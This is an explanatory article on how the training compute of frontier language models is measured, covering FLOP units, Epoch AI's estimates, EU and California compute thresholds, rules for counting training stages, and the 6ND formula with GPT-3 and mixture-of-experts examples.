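# Measuring the training compute of frontier language models and defining the compute record

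## What training compute is and why its record is tracked

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in late May 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects such figures. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in a September 2026 summary. The language model with the most training compute to date holds the compute record.

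The notation 3e23 means 3 × 10^23, or 3 followed by 23 zeros. Grok 4's training compute is about 1,700 times GPT-3's, a little over three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run used 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, enough to keep 100,000 of them busy for about a hundred days. It also estimates that the run cost $490 million and consumed 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. These Grok 4 figures rest largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch describes as "often vague".

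### Where the operations come from

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed pattern of calculations that combines them with input text. The text is split into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. During training, the computer takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token at each point, a calculation called the forward pass. The training program then compares each prediction with the actual next token. In the backward pass, it works back through the model's layers to find how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. The program adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to more text, and a large model goes through this cycle for trillions of tokens.

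Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying an incoming number by a parameter and adding the product to a running sum. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, each requiring one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about two million FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as many, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, because the program has to calculate both the adjustment to each layer's parameters and the error to pass back to the previous layer. Training compute therefore grows with the size of the model and the amount of text, and a developer can increase either.

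Developers train a model in stages. The first, pre-training, teaches the model to predict text from a huge and varied collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which developers then fine-tune by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a body of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and the training program rewards good ones and penalizes bad ones, based on human preferences or an automatic check of, say, a mathematical result. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both part of post-training, in which developers alternate between such techniques and rounds of testing. Using the trained model to answer questions is called inference.

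### Totals, speeds and an older unit

FLOP measures a total number of operations, while floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The two are easy to confuse, partly because authors write "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and can therefore perform about 1.9e20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, a single A100 would take about 30 years to train GPT-3 and about 51,000 years to train Grok 4. Real runs spread the work over thousands of chips, none of which runs at its peak speed throughout.

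The distinction between available and used compute matters when reading news about data centers. Lee (2025) calculated how much training the largest site could do in a month in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, published in December. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, so twenty such runs come to 4.2e26 FLOP, not far short of Grok 4's total. That figure is the site's capacity, and it isn't evidence that anyone has used that much compute to train one model.

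Older papers often use the petaFLOP/s-day, the work of a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64e19 FLOP, and GPT-3's total is roughly 3,500 of them. Epoch rounds the unit to 1e20, which overstates it by 16%. Operation counts also depend on how one treats the multiply-add, a multiplication and an addition that the chip performs as one instruction. Some authors and measuring tools count it as one operation. Epoch counts it as two, as chip makers usually do in their speed figures.

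A factor of two can decide which model holds the compute record, though it hardly shows on most charts because the vertical axis is logarithmic and each step up means ten times as much compute. Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP has Grok 3, the predecessor of Grok 4, at 4.6e26 FLOP, only 8% below Grok 4. That gap is smaller than the error from rounding the petaFLOP/s-day.

### The case for compute as a measure

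People track the record mainly because models with more training compute tend to be more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss also tend to perform better on practical tasks. In 2024, Epoch called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have".

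How well compute predicts performance depends on which models are compared. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They split the differences in score into four parts: compute, release period, developer, and a remainder particular to each model. In their regression, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% across the models of ten major developers. Its share was much larger at the frontier, where it accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top scorer of the first period, and 88% of that of OpenAI's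 GPT-4.5, the top scorer of the last.

The frontier result is somewhat uncertain because it relies on two models and the compute of GPT-4.5 is not public. Mertens and colleagues report that frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over their period. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4e25 FLOP. Dividing that by 5,000 would give Llama 2 70B less than a twentieth of GPT-3's compute, which is hardly credible. The study most likely uses a much higher figure for GPT-4.5 than Epoch does. If that figure is too high, the share attributed to scale would also be too high, so 88% looks like an upper estimate.

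A second advantage of compute is that total FLOP can be compared across models with different architectures, parameter counts and mixes of training text. Test scores quickly become less useful, because models improve until a test no longer distinguishes between them. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can tune a model to do well on a particular benchmark but, with given algorithms, cannot cut its training compute without making the model worse.

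Because of these properties, lawmakers have used training compute to set regulatory thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, and its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 1e26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators can apply a compute threshold early because developers can estimate the total before training begins, and cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. Training costs also rise with compute, which keeps small firms and university groups below the threshold.

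Forecasters use the record as a starting point. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and anyone who expects the trend to hold can extend it. In 2024, Epoch tested this kind of extrapolation on past data. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming fourfold growth a year, its researchers got 1e25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4's estimated training compute is 2e25 FLOP, so the result was close, although the growth rate came from data that included GPT-4. Other projections also use the size of the largest run. For example, Epoch AI's scenarios for how many models will cross given thresholds by 2030 take investment in the largest run as one of three inputs.

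### What the number leaves out

Two models with equal training compute can differ widely in ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, from field-wide progress alone, reaching a given test score would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024. Within a single developer's models, after adjusting for release period, they found that the model at the 90th percentile turned compute into test performance 41 times more efficiently than the model at the 10th. Some of that spread reflects specialized models doing badly on a general test. Still, it is larger than the difference in training compute between GPT-4 and Grok 4, which is a factor of about 24, so the model trained with the most compute is not necessarily the most capable.

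A FLOP total also doesn't measure the quality of the data. A trillion tokens of careful prose take as much compute to process as a trillion tokens of spam. Distillation makes this omission worse because a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up abilities that were developed with someone else's compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model.

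Training compute also leaves out the compute spent when a model is in use, and this omitted amount has grown. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their performance on hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pre-training. Epoch normally falls back on test scores to estimate the compute of secretive developers' models, but it does not do so for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the usual relationship between score and training compute may not hold for them. The data of Mertens and colleagues end in March 2025, so their strong result for the frontier rests mostly on data from before this shift.

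The count for a finished model also omits the experiments and abandoned attempts that came before it. In a comparison that included OpenAI and the Chinese company MiniMax, Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a small fraction of what developers spend on compute for research and development.

Regulators also face a gap between capability and risk. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. They cite Sara Hooker, who doubts that compute is a sound proxy for risk and expects fixed thresholds to become obsolete quickly. They propose using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer testing. The compute record seems to deserve a similarly limited use. It is good evidence of how much the largest developers are prepared to spend on a single model,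 but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do, and probably becomes weaker every year.

### Epoch AI and its database

Most published figures on training compute trace back to Epoch AI, which was founded in 2021 and maintains a public database of machine learning models. The database includes models from as early as 1950 and held over 3,700 by November 2026, up from over 3,500 that July. Anyone may download and reuse the data for free, and the file is updated daily according to its documentation, *Data on AI Models* (2025). Staff find models through literature reviews, leaderboards, company announcements and a weekly automated search, and aim to add major models within two weeks of release.

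When a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch records that number. Otherwise, Epoch's staff estimate the number and label its uncertainty. "Confident" means accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 30. The true value behind a speculative entry of 1e26 FLOP could be anywhere from about 3e24 to 3e27 FLOP, a range that includes the training compute of both GPT-4 and Grok 4.

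The database also sorts models into groups, whose definitions matter when comparing charts. "Large-scale" models are those trained with more than 1e23 FLOP. In the July 2026 copy, "frontier" models were those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. By November, the definition had narrowed to the top five.

Coverage depends on what developers choose to reveal. When *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) first compiled the large-scale group, it confirmed 81 models and listed another 86 that might belong but lacked published details. Some laboratories may also train large models without announcing them, so the record is only the highest training compute among known models.

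Charts published by others seldom provide an independent check on Epoch's estimates. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the largest total to date month by month, and Our World in Data has used Epoch's dataset for its brief history of artificial intelligence. Both draw on Epoch's numbers, so an error in Epoch's estimates appears in both, and agreement between them is little evidence that the estimates are correct.

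Suppose a company announces a new model and someone asks whether it used more training compute than Grok 4. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute, so the person answering must first decide which stages of development to count. They can then calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and its data, or estimate it from the chips used, the running time or other available evidence. Next, they must compare the result with the existing record under the same rules, accounting for the uncertainty in both figures. They can then examine how fast the record has grown, what a long gap between records means, and when the next one is likely to be set.

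## Deciding which computation belongs to a model's training

Suppose a developer pre-trained a language model with 1e26 FLOP, used another 4e25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, and then released it. A larger in-house model, which had taken 3e26 FLOP to train, used 2e25 FLOP to write problems and worked solutions for the new model to learn from. Failed training runs used another 3e25 FLOP. The released model's training compute is 1e26 FLOP if only pre-training counts and 4.9e26 FLOP if all of this computation counts.

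The choice of what to count mattered less a few years ago. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, so leaving out everything else would have lowered a total by at most 10%. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of compute and often go uncounted. Even a 10% omission is larger than the 8% gap between Grok 3 and Grok 4 in Epoch's list, so counting a stage for one model but not the other can put them in the wrong order.

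### Five published rules

The AI Act's threshold of 1e25 FLOP applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Its preamble extends this to methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model has produced). Under the European Commission's more detailed *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

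The Commission counts compute more narrowly at its lower threshold of 1e23 FLOP, which it treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts toward this threshold. The same model can therefore have two official totals, one that includes the compute used to generate synthetic data and one that probably doesn't.

California has a higher threshold and a shorter definition. *Senate Bill No. 53*, signed in September 2025, applies to models that took more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model, so upgrading and renaming an old model doesn't reset the count. However, the definition doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation,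 and the Legislature didn't define "material".

The other three rules have no legal force. In its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, sets out what it thinks its members should report. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, explains what goes into the figures that most researchers use. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, needed a compute figure for the narrower purpose of predicting models' test scores.

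All five rules count pre-training. The table shows how they treat the rest.

| Rule | Reused base model | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Generating synthetic data | Training the teacher | Failed runs and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, cumulative count | Counted | Counted | Counted unless the data is public | Left out | Left out if they help only through lessons people learn |
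| California Legislature | Counted | Counted | No stated rule | No stated rule | No stated rule |
| Frontier Model Forum | Counted if developers train the combined model further | No stated rule | No stated rule | No stated rule | Discarded branches left out |
| Epoch AI | Counted | Fine-tuning in a separate column | No stated rule | No stated rule | No stated rule |
| Pimpale and colleagues | No stated rule | Left out | No stated rule | No stated rule | No stated rule |

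More than half of the cells are marked "no stated rule". Two careful people applying the same rule to the same model could disagree about any of those cells.

### A base model that already exists

Disputes about whether to count pre-training arise when another developer did it, or when the same developer did it for an earlier product. Suppose a company downloads an open model that took 1e26 FLOP to train and trains it for another 1e24 FLOP. Most of the new model's abilities come from the first run, because the second run started from the parameter values that the first produced. Reporting only 1e24 FLOP would group the model with others that used about a hundredth of its total training compute.

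Epoch AI includes the training compute of any pre-trained base model used as a component in the new model's total. The European Commission does the same when a developer starts from existing parameters, or merges or averages the parameters of several models. The Frontier Model Forum looks at whether developers trained the parts together. If they join several models and train the result further, all the compute counts toward one model. A chat model and a separate safety filter that only work side by side count as two models, each with its own total.

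Without such a rule, a developer could stay below a threshold by building a model in steps. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, sort the ways around a threshold into four groups: fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and inference. In model expansion, a developer takes a small trained model, adds layers or widens the existing ones, and continues training. A count that began at the expansion would omit the compute used to train the small model. The Commission's rule on inherited parameters includes that compute.

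Including a base model's compute in the total for every model built on it leads to double counting. If ten companies each fine-tune the same 1e26 FLOP model, their ten totals add up to more than 1e27 FLOP, although the chips performed little more than 1e26. These totals can still be used to compare individual models, but they can't be added up to find how much compute the industry used, and a model's total can't be treated as the compute its latest developer used.

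Regulators must also separate the model from the developer to decide who is responsible for a modified model. The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be its provider if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. In the ledger, a separate company that performed the 4e25 FLOP of reinforcement learning on the 1e26 FLOP base model would exceed that threshold, but one that used 3e25 would not. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold becomes a third of 1e25 FLOP for a model that already poses systemic risk and a third of 1e23 FLOP for any other. The guidelines on modifiers don't cover a chain of companies that each add 30% to the previous company's model. Such a chain could more than double the original compute without any of the companies becoming a provider.

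California's law is less clear on this point. The compute of the original run counts toward the model's total, but the law defines a "frontier developer" by how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. A small company that adds 1e24 FLOP to another firm's 2e26 FLOP model has a frontier model but probably isn't a frontier developer, though a court could read the two definitions together and decide otherwise.

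When a provider keeps working on its own model, the Commission treats all that work as part of the same model's lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run and continues after release. Further training can therefore raise the total while customers are already using the model. A provider whose first estimate is below 1e25 FLOP must keep monitoring its compute in case later training takes the model over the threshold.

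### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning was easy to ignore when it used only a few percent of a model's training compute. Developers seldom published a figure for it, and one base model can have dozens of fine-tuned versions. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, so its standard would allow a developer to leave out a stage that used 2% of the compute. It also proposes that when several versions of a base model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one from each period of, say, six months.

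Pimpale and colleagues left out post-training, including training on human or AI feedback. They also adjusted the pre-training figure. Developers often train a small model on more text than would be efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards, so the adjustment replaces each model's compute with the least compute that, according to a scaling law, could have reached the same loss. This makes sense for predicting test scores, but the result is no longer the number of operations the chips performed, so it shouldn't go in the same column as ordinary totals. In tests on past data from 38 models, Pimpale and colleagues' most accurate method started from release dates instead of compute. They also used release dates for their final forecasts, because developers no longer publish the compute of most frontier models.

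The argument for including these stages is that they change what the model can do, and reinforcement learning can now use a great deal of compute. In the ledger, it uses 40% as much as pre-training. Counting only pre-training would give this model the same total as an otherwise identical model with no reinforcement learning. If a threshold applies, excluding reinforcement learning also gives developers a reason to move compute into it.

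Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, which loses no information as long as someone fills in both columns. However, the boundary between the columns can depend on wording. Epoch counts training as fine-tuning if the developers describe it that way or clearly used a pre-trained model in a distinct phase. A developer that ends training with a few hundred billion tokens of mathematics could call this the last part of pre-training or the first part of fine-tuning, and Epoch's main figure would change with that choice even though the operations were the same. The documentation also has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, so a reader who finds one large total for a reasoning model needs to check the notes to see what it covers.

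It is also unclear which operations in reinforcement learning count toward training compute. The model has to generate answers before the training program can reward the good ones, and generating them takes compute but doesn't itself change any parameters. The answers clearly contribute to the model's abilities, so the compute used to generate them belongs in the Commission's cumulative count. Whether it also belongs in the Commission's narrower count is debatable, because that depends on how one interprets the word "directly".

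Some developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score the main model's answers. The Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train it. This omits little if the reward model is small, but the exemption has no upper limit, so it would omit a lot if a developer pre-trained a reward model as big as the main model.

### Synthetic data and the teacher model

The European Commission counts the forward passes that generate synthetic data, including data the developer later throws away, because the developer chooses to use that compute to make another model better. Text written by people adds only the compute needed to process it, since writing it used no FLOP. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count because the developer couldn't have picked the best 10 without generating the others.

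The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. This is sensible for a company that collects billions of web pages, some of them written by chatbots. But if the developer in the ledger, which makes its own data, published its problems and solutions, the 2e25 FLOP used to generate them could be excluded from the total, even though the model would be the same.

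The larger dispute is over whether to count the compute used to train the teacher, the in-house model that wrote the data. Training it took 3e26 FLOP, three times as much as pre-training the released model. The Commission excludes the parent model's training compute in distillation. Together with its rule on synthetic data, this means that the provider counts the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it. In effect, a developer counts the full 3e26 FLOP if it starts from the teacher's parameters, but none of it if it trains on the teacher's outputs, however many it uses.

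This line is easy to apply, but it lets a company train a very large model, never release it, and sell a much smaller student whose official total is modest. The student would have some of the abilities that the larger model gained from its 3e26 FLOP of training. Pistillo and Villalobos list distillation as a loophole under model reuse, along with kickstarting and reincarnation. In these two related methods, a new model gets a head start in reinforcement learning from an older one.

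Counting the teacher's compute in full also causes problems. The same 3e26 FLOP would appear in the total of every student, and if the teacher had its own teacher, that model's compute would be included too. A student trained on a thousand of the teacher's answers would be assigned as much of the teacher's compute as one trained on a trillion tokens of them, and there is no accepted way to assign a fair share. The teacher may also belong to another company that discloses nothing, in which case the student's developer couldn't calculate the student's total. It seems better to exclude the teacher's compute from the total but list the teacher and its estimated compute alongside it.

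### Failed and restarted runs

Large training runs rarely go straight from start to finish. A chip may fail and stop the run. The engineers then restart it from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. Sometimes the loss jumps, and they return to an earlier copy and change the settings. Occasionally they abandon a model.

The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It also leaves out recomputation for a similar reason. In recomputation, the training program deletes intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again for the backward pass, which adds operations but doesn't improve the model. The Commission exempts recomputation too. It doesn't mention failed runs, but it exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which describes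 most of them.

The main argument for including failed runs is that they use money and chip time. They belong in an account of what a developer spent, but they are a poor measure of how much training the released model received. A model that needed three attempts isn't three times as trained as one that worked the first time. Including failed runs would also move models up the rankings because of bad luck or poor engineering.

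A harder case is when a developer trains four branches of a model to the end and keeps the one with the best test scores. Under the Frontier Model Forum's rule, only that branch counts. The Commission hasn't addressed this case, but its argument about the 100 samples applies here too, since the developer needed all four branches to find the best. If discarded data counts because it made selection possible, it would seem that discarded branches should also count.

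The estimation method can also unintentionally determine which computation is counted. An estimate based on chips and running time will often include repeated work and recomputation, while one based on the size of the model and its data leaves both out. A careful reader therefore checks whether two totals came from the same method before comparing them.

### Experiments and earlier research

Before the final run, developers try ideas on smaller models, test mixtures of data and train models they never release. Epoch AI found that final runs account for a minority of research and development compute, so adding a developer's research compute to its model's total would at least double that total.

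Research also builds on other people's research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 techniques used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. For each paper, it added up the compute of every model that its authors trained. Experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took 4e19 FLOP in 2017. Those for RMSNorm, a way to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, took 1.4e20 FLOP, and those for FlashAttention, a faster way to perform one of the transformer's main calculations, took 6.2e20 FLOP.

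The transformer paper shows the difference between research compute and training compute. In a worked example, Epoch AI calculated that training one of the paper's models took about 7e18 FLOP. Barnett's figure for all the models in the paper is nearly six times as large. Only the first figure is the training compute of a model. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different people.

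Both are tiny by the standards of a frontier model. GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP is about 500 times the figure for FlashAttention. A quarter of the 36 techniques needed almost no operations. ZeRO, a method for spreading the memory needs of a large model across many chips, required a powerful cluster, but only for short tests. The compute behind the other techniques grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Barnett projects that the median technique of this kind will take 1e24 FLOP in 2028, still 10 to 100 times less than the training compute of frontier models in 2025.

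These small numbers are consistent with the finding that research takes more compute than final runs, because the two studies measure different things. Barnett counted only the experiments in each technique's first paper. He left out failed ideas, unpublished trials and later tests at larger scale, and he describes his figures as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. A company's budget includes all of this work, along with models it never releases.

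His catalog also shows why nobody could attribute research to a single model. Only 5 of the 17 techniques he recorded for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself. The remaining 12 came from other organizations, whose experiments helped every developer that read the papers. Including the transformer's 4e19 FLOP in every language model's total would make no visible difference, and dividing it among them would be arbitrary. Research compute is a useful measure of a company or a field, but for one model's training, the Commission's exemption for exploratory research is the only workable choice.

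The Commission also excludes the compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, as long as this testing doesn't improve the model's capabilities. More thorough testing of this kind therefore doesn't bring a developer closer to the threshold.

### Adding up the ledger

The next table totals the imaginary model under three rules, assuming that the developer kept its synthetic data private.

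| Entry | Pre-training only | European Commission, cumulative count | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base model | 1e26 | 1e26 | 1e26 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 4e25 | 4e25 |
| Generating synthetic data | – | 2e25 | 2e25 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 3e26 |
| Failed runs | – | – | 3e25 |
| **Total** | **1e26** | **1.6e26** | **4.9e26** |

The highest total is almost five times the lowest, mostly because of the teacher, which accounts for 61% of the last column. Without the teacher, the totals would range only from 1e26 to 1.9e26. Counting failed runs changes the total less than counting reinforcement learning does. A person with limited time should first find out whether the model had a large teacher.

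The counting rule also determines whether the model exceeds a legal threshold. California's law applies above 1e26, so counting pre-training alone puts this model exactly at the limit. Counting the stages that the Legislature named, the original run and reinforcement learning, gives 1.4e26 and makes it a frontier model. The model exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 1e25 under every rule, because even the lowest total is ten times that figure. For a model with one-twentieth of the compute, the totals would be 5e24, 8e24 and 2.45e25, and only the count that includes everything would exceed the EU threshold.

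The 4.9e26 total is not comparable to Epoch's figure for Grok 4, though the two are within 2% of each other, because the 4.9e26 includes computation for a teacher model and failed runs. If xAI also used computation for these purposes, the same rule would raise Grok 4's total. Whichever rule a compute record uses, it has to apply to every model in the series.

### Stating the stages before the sum

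The safest way to publish a figure is to list the compute for each stage, then add it up under a named rule. For the imaginary model, the entry would list pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately, followed by the total of 1.6e26 FLOP, labelled "European Commission, cumulative count". The teacher and the failed runs would appear below the total, marked as excluded. Readers who prefer another rule could then calculate their own total. The Commission expects to revise its exemptions as the technology develops, and the list would let people recalculate old entries under the new rules, which they couldn't do from a total alone.

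Listing each training stage on a separate line also makes errors easier to handle. An estimator may know pre-training compute to within 20%, because the developer published the size of the model and its data, but have only a rough idea of the compute used for reinforcement learning. A single total hides which estimate is more reliable. It also fails to distinguish a stage that didn't happen, which should be listed as zero, from one that nobody has estimated, which should be left blank.

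Recording compute by stage takes more work, and it is harder to apply when a developer discloses only a total. Suppose a company announces only that its model took 1.6e26 FLOP. If reinforcement learning and synthetic data could make up anywhere from 10% to 50% of that, pre-training took between 8e25 and 1.44e26 FLOP. Entering a single value for each stage would replace a precise total with several guesses. It is better to record the total as disclosed, note which stages it is known or likely to cover, and give any breakdown as a range.

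Existing laws won't supply much of the missing information. California requires frontier developers to state a model's release date, languages and intended uses in a transparency report, but doesn't require them to include its training compute. European providers must send the Commission their estimate of training compute, to two significant figures, and describe how they reached it. That notification isn't made to the public, and it gives the compute as a single total.

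The Commission also allows an error margin of 30%. On a total of 1.6e26 FLOP, that comes to 4.8e25 FLOP, more than the developer in the ledger used for reinforcement learning. An outsider who saw only the total couldn't tell whether it included that stage.

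## Counting operations from the model and its data

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it processed in training, anyone can calculate its pre-training compute with the formula C = 6ND. Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. When Epoch AI has the information for both methods, it prefers this one to estimating from chips and running time, because the chip method usually requires an assumption about how close the chips came to their peak speed.

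### Why six operations

For each token, the forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for a model with N parameters. The backward pass takes twice as many, 4N, so the two passes together take 6N. Training on D tokens therefore takes 6ND operations.

This count leaves out some operations that add little to the total. The training program also has to adjust the parameters, but it does this only once per batch of text, and a large model's batch contains millions of tokens. Epoch AI says that people estimating compute can often ignore this step. The model also performs some arithmetic on each layer's outputs, such as rescaling them, but a layer has far fewer outputs than parameters. For example, a layer with 12,288 inputs and 12,288 outputs has 151 million parameters.

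Two papers on scaling laws made the rule standard. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used 6N operations per token to compare models of many sizes. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added up the operations of each part of the model and checked the total against 6ND. Both groups assumed the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass.

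Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding from the parameter count N, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The embedding is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and looking up a row in it takes no arithmetic. At the output, however, the chip multiplies by a table of the same size to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one, which takes two operations per entry in the forward pass. If the model uses one table for both purposes, including it once in N gives the right count. If it has two separate tables, the first adds parameters but almost no operations, so counting both makes 6ND slightly too high.

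Whether to count the embedding table matters most for small models. GPT-3's table has about 618 million entries, or 0.35% of its parameters. In the smallest GPT-3 model, the table holds about 31% of the 125 million parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) found that leaving out the output layer causes a large, systematic error for small models. This can distort a scaling law, because researchers fit the curve to small models and extend it to large ones. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compared three counting formulas and got fitted exponents ranging from 0.065 to 0.074. For a model large enough to hold the compute record, counting the embedding barely changes the total.

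### GPT-3 as a worked example

GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175e9 × 300e9 = 3.15e23 FLOP

OpenAI reported 3.14e23 FLOP in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The small difference comes from rounding, since OpenAI used 174.6 billion parameters.

One can also calculate the parameter count from the model's dimensions, which helps when a developer publishes only those or when a stated count looks wrong. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so it represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. In the standard transformer design, each layer has about 12 × width² parameters: 4 × width² in the attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and 8 × width² in the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. For GPT-3 this gives 12 × 96 × 12,288² = 173.9 billion. Adding the embedding and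 a small table for token positions brings the count to 174.6 billion, the same as OpenAI's.

Newer models often depart from this design, so the factor of 12 doesn't always apply. For instance, the two parts of each layer may have a different size ratio. In that case it is safer to add up the sizes of the individual matrices, or to load the published code and count the parameters with software.

### Mixture-of-experts models

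GPT-3 is a dense model, which means that every token passes through all of its parameters. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many separate blocks of parameters called experts. A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token, and the others add nothing to the operation count for that token. In 6ND, N must therefore be the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for any one token.

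A recent open training run shows how much this matters. Marin is a project to train language models in public, run by the nonprofit Open Athena. In September 2026, Open Athena announced, in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, that it was training a model with 535 billion parameters in total, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. The calculation is:

6 × 23e9 × 18e12 = 2.5e24 FLOP

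Using the total parameter count would give 6 × 535e9 × 18e12 = 5.8e25 FLOP, about 23 times the correct figure. That is almost six times the European Union's 1e25 threshold and nearly three times GPT-4's training compute. The correct figure is a quarter of the threshold and about 1/200 of Grok 4's training compute.

Open Athena expected pre-training to end on December 1. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that it finished on November 5 after processing the full 18 trillion tokens, so the calculation needs no change. The project wants to use the model as a base for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which would add to the total. Both inputs are rounded, which alone could put the result off by up to 5%.

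The "535B-A23B" in the model's name means that it has 535 billion parameters in total, of which 23 billion are active for each token. In its expert layers, the router picks 8 of 384 experts (about 2%) for each token, and 2 further shared experts process every token. The active share of all parameters is higher, at 4.3%, because the shared experts and the attention layers work on every token. An outsider who knows only the number of experts therefore can't calculate the active parameter count by multiplying the total by the fraction of experts chosen.

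Dial also gives approximate compute for two earlier Marin models, so the 6ND rule can be checked against the developer's own numbers. The first model had 16 billion active parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. The rule gives 9.6e22 FLOP, and Dial gives about 1e23. The second had 2 billion active parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, and both the rule and Dial give 1.2e23 FLOP.

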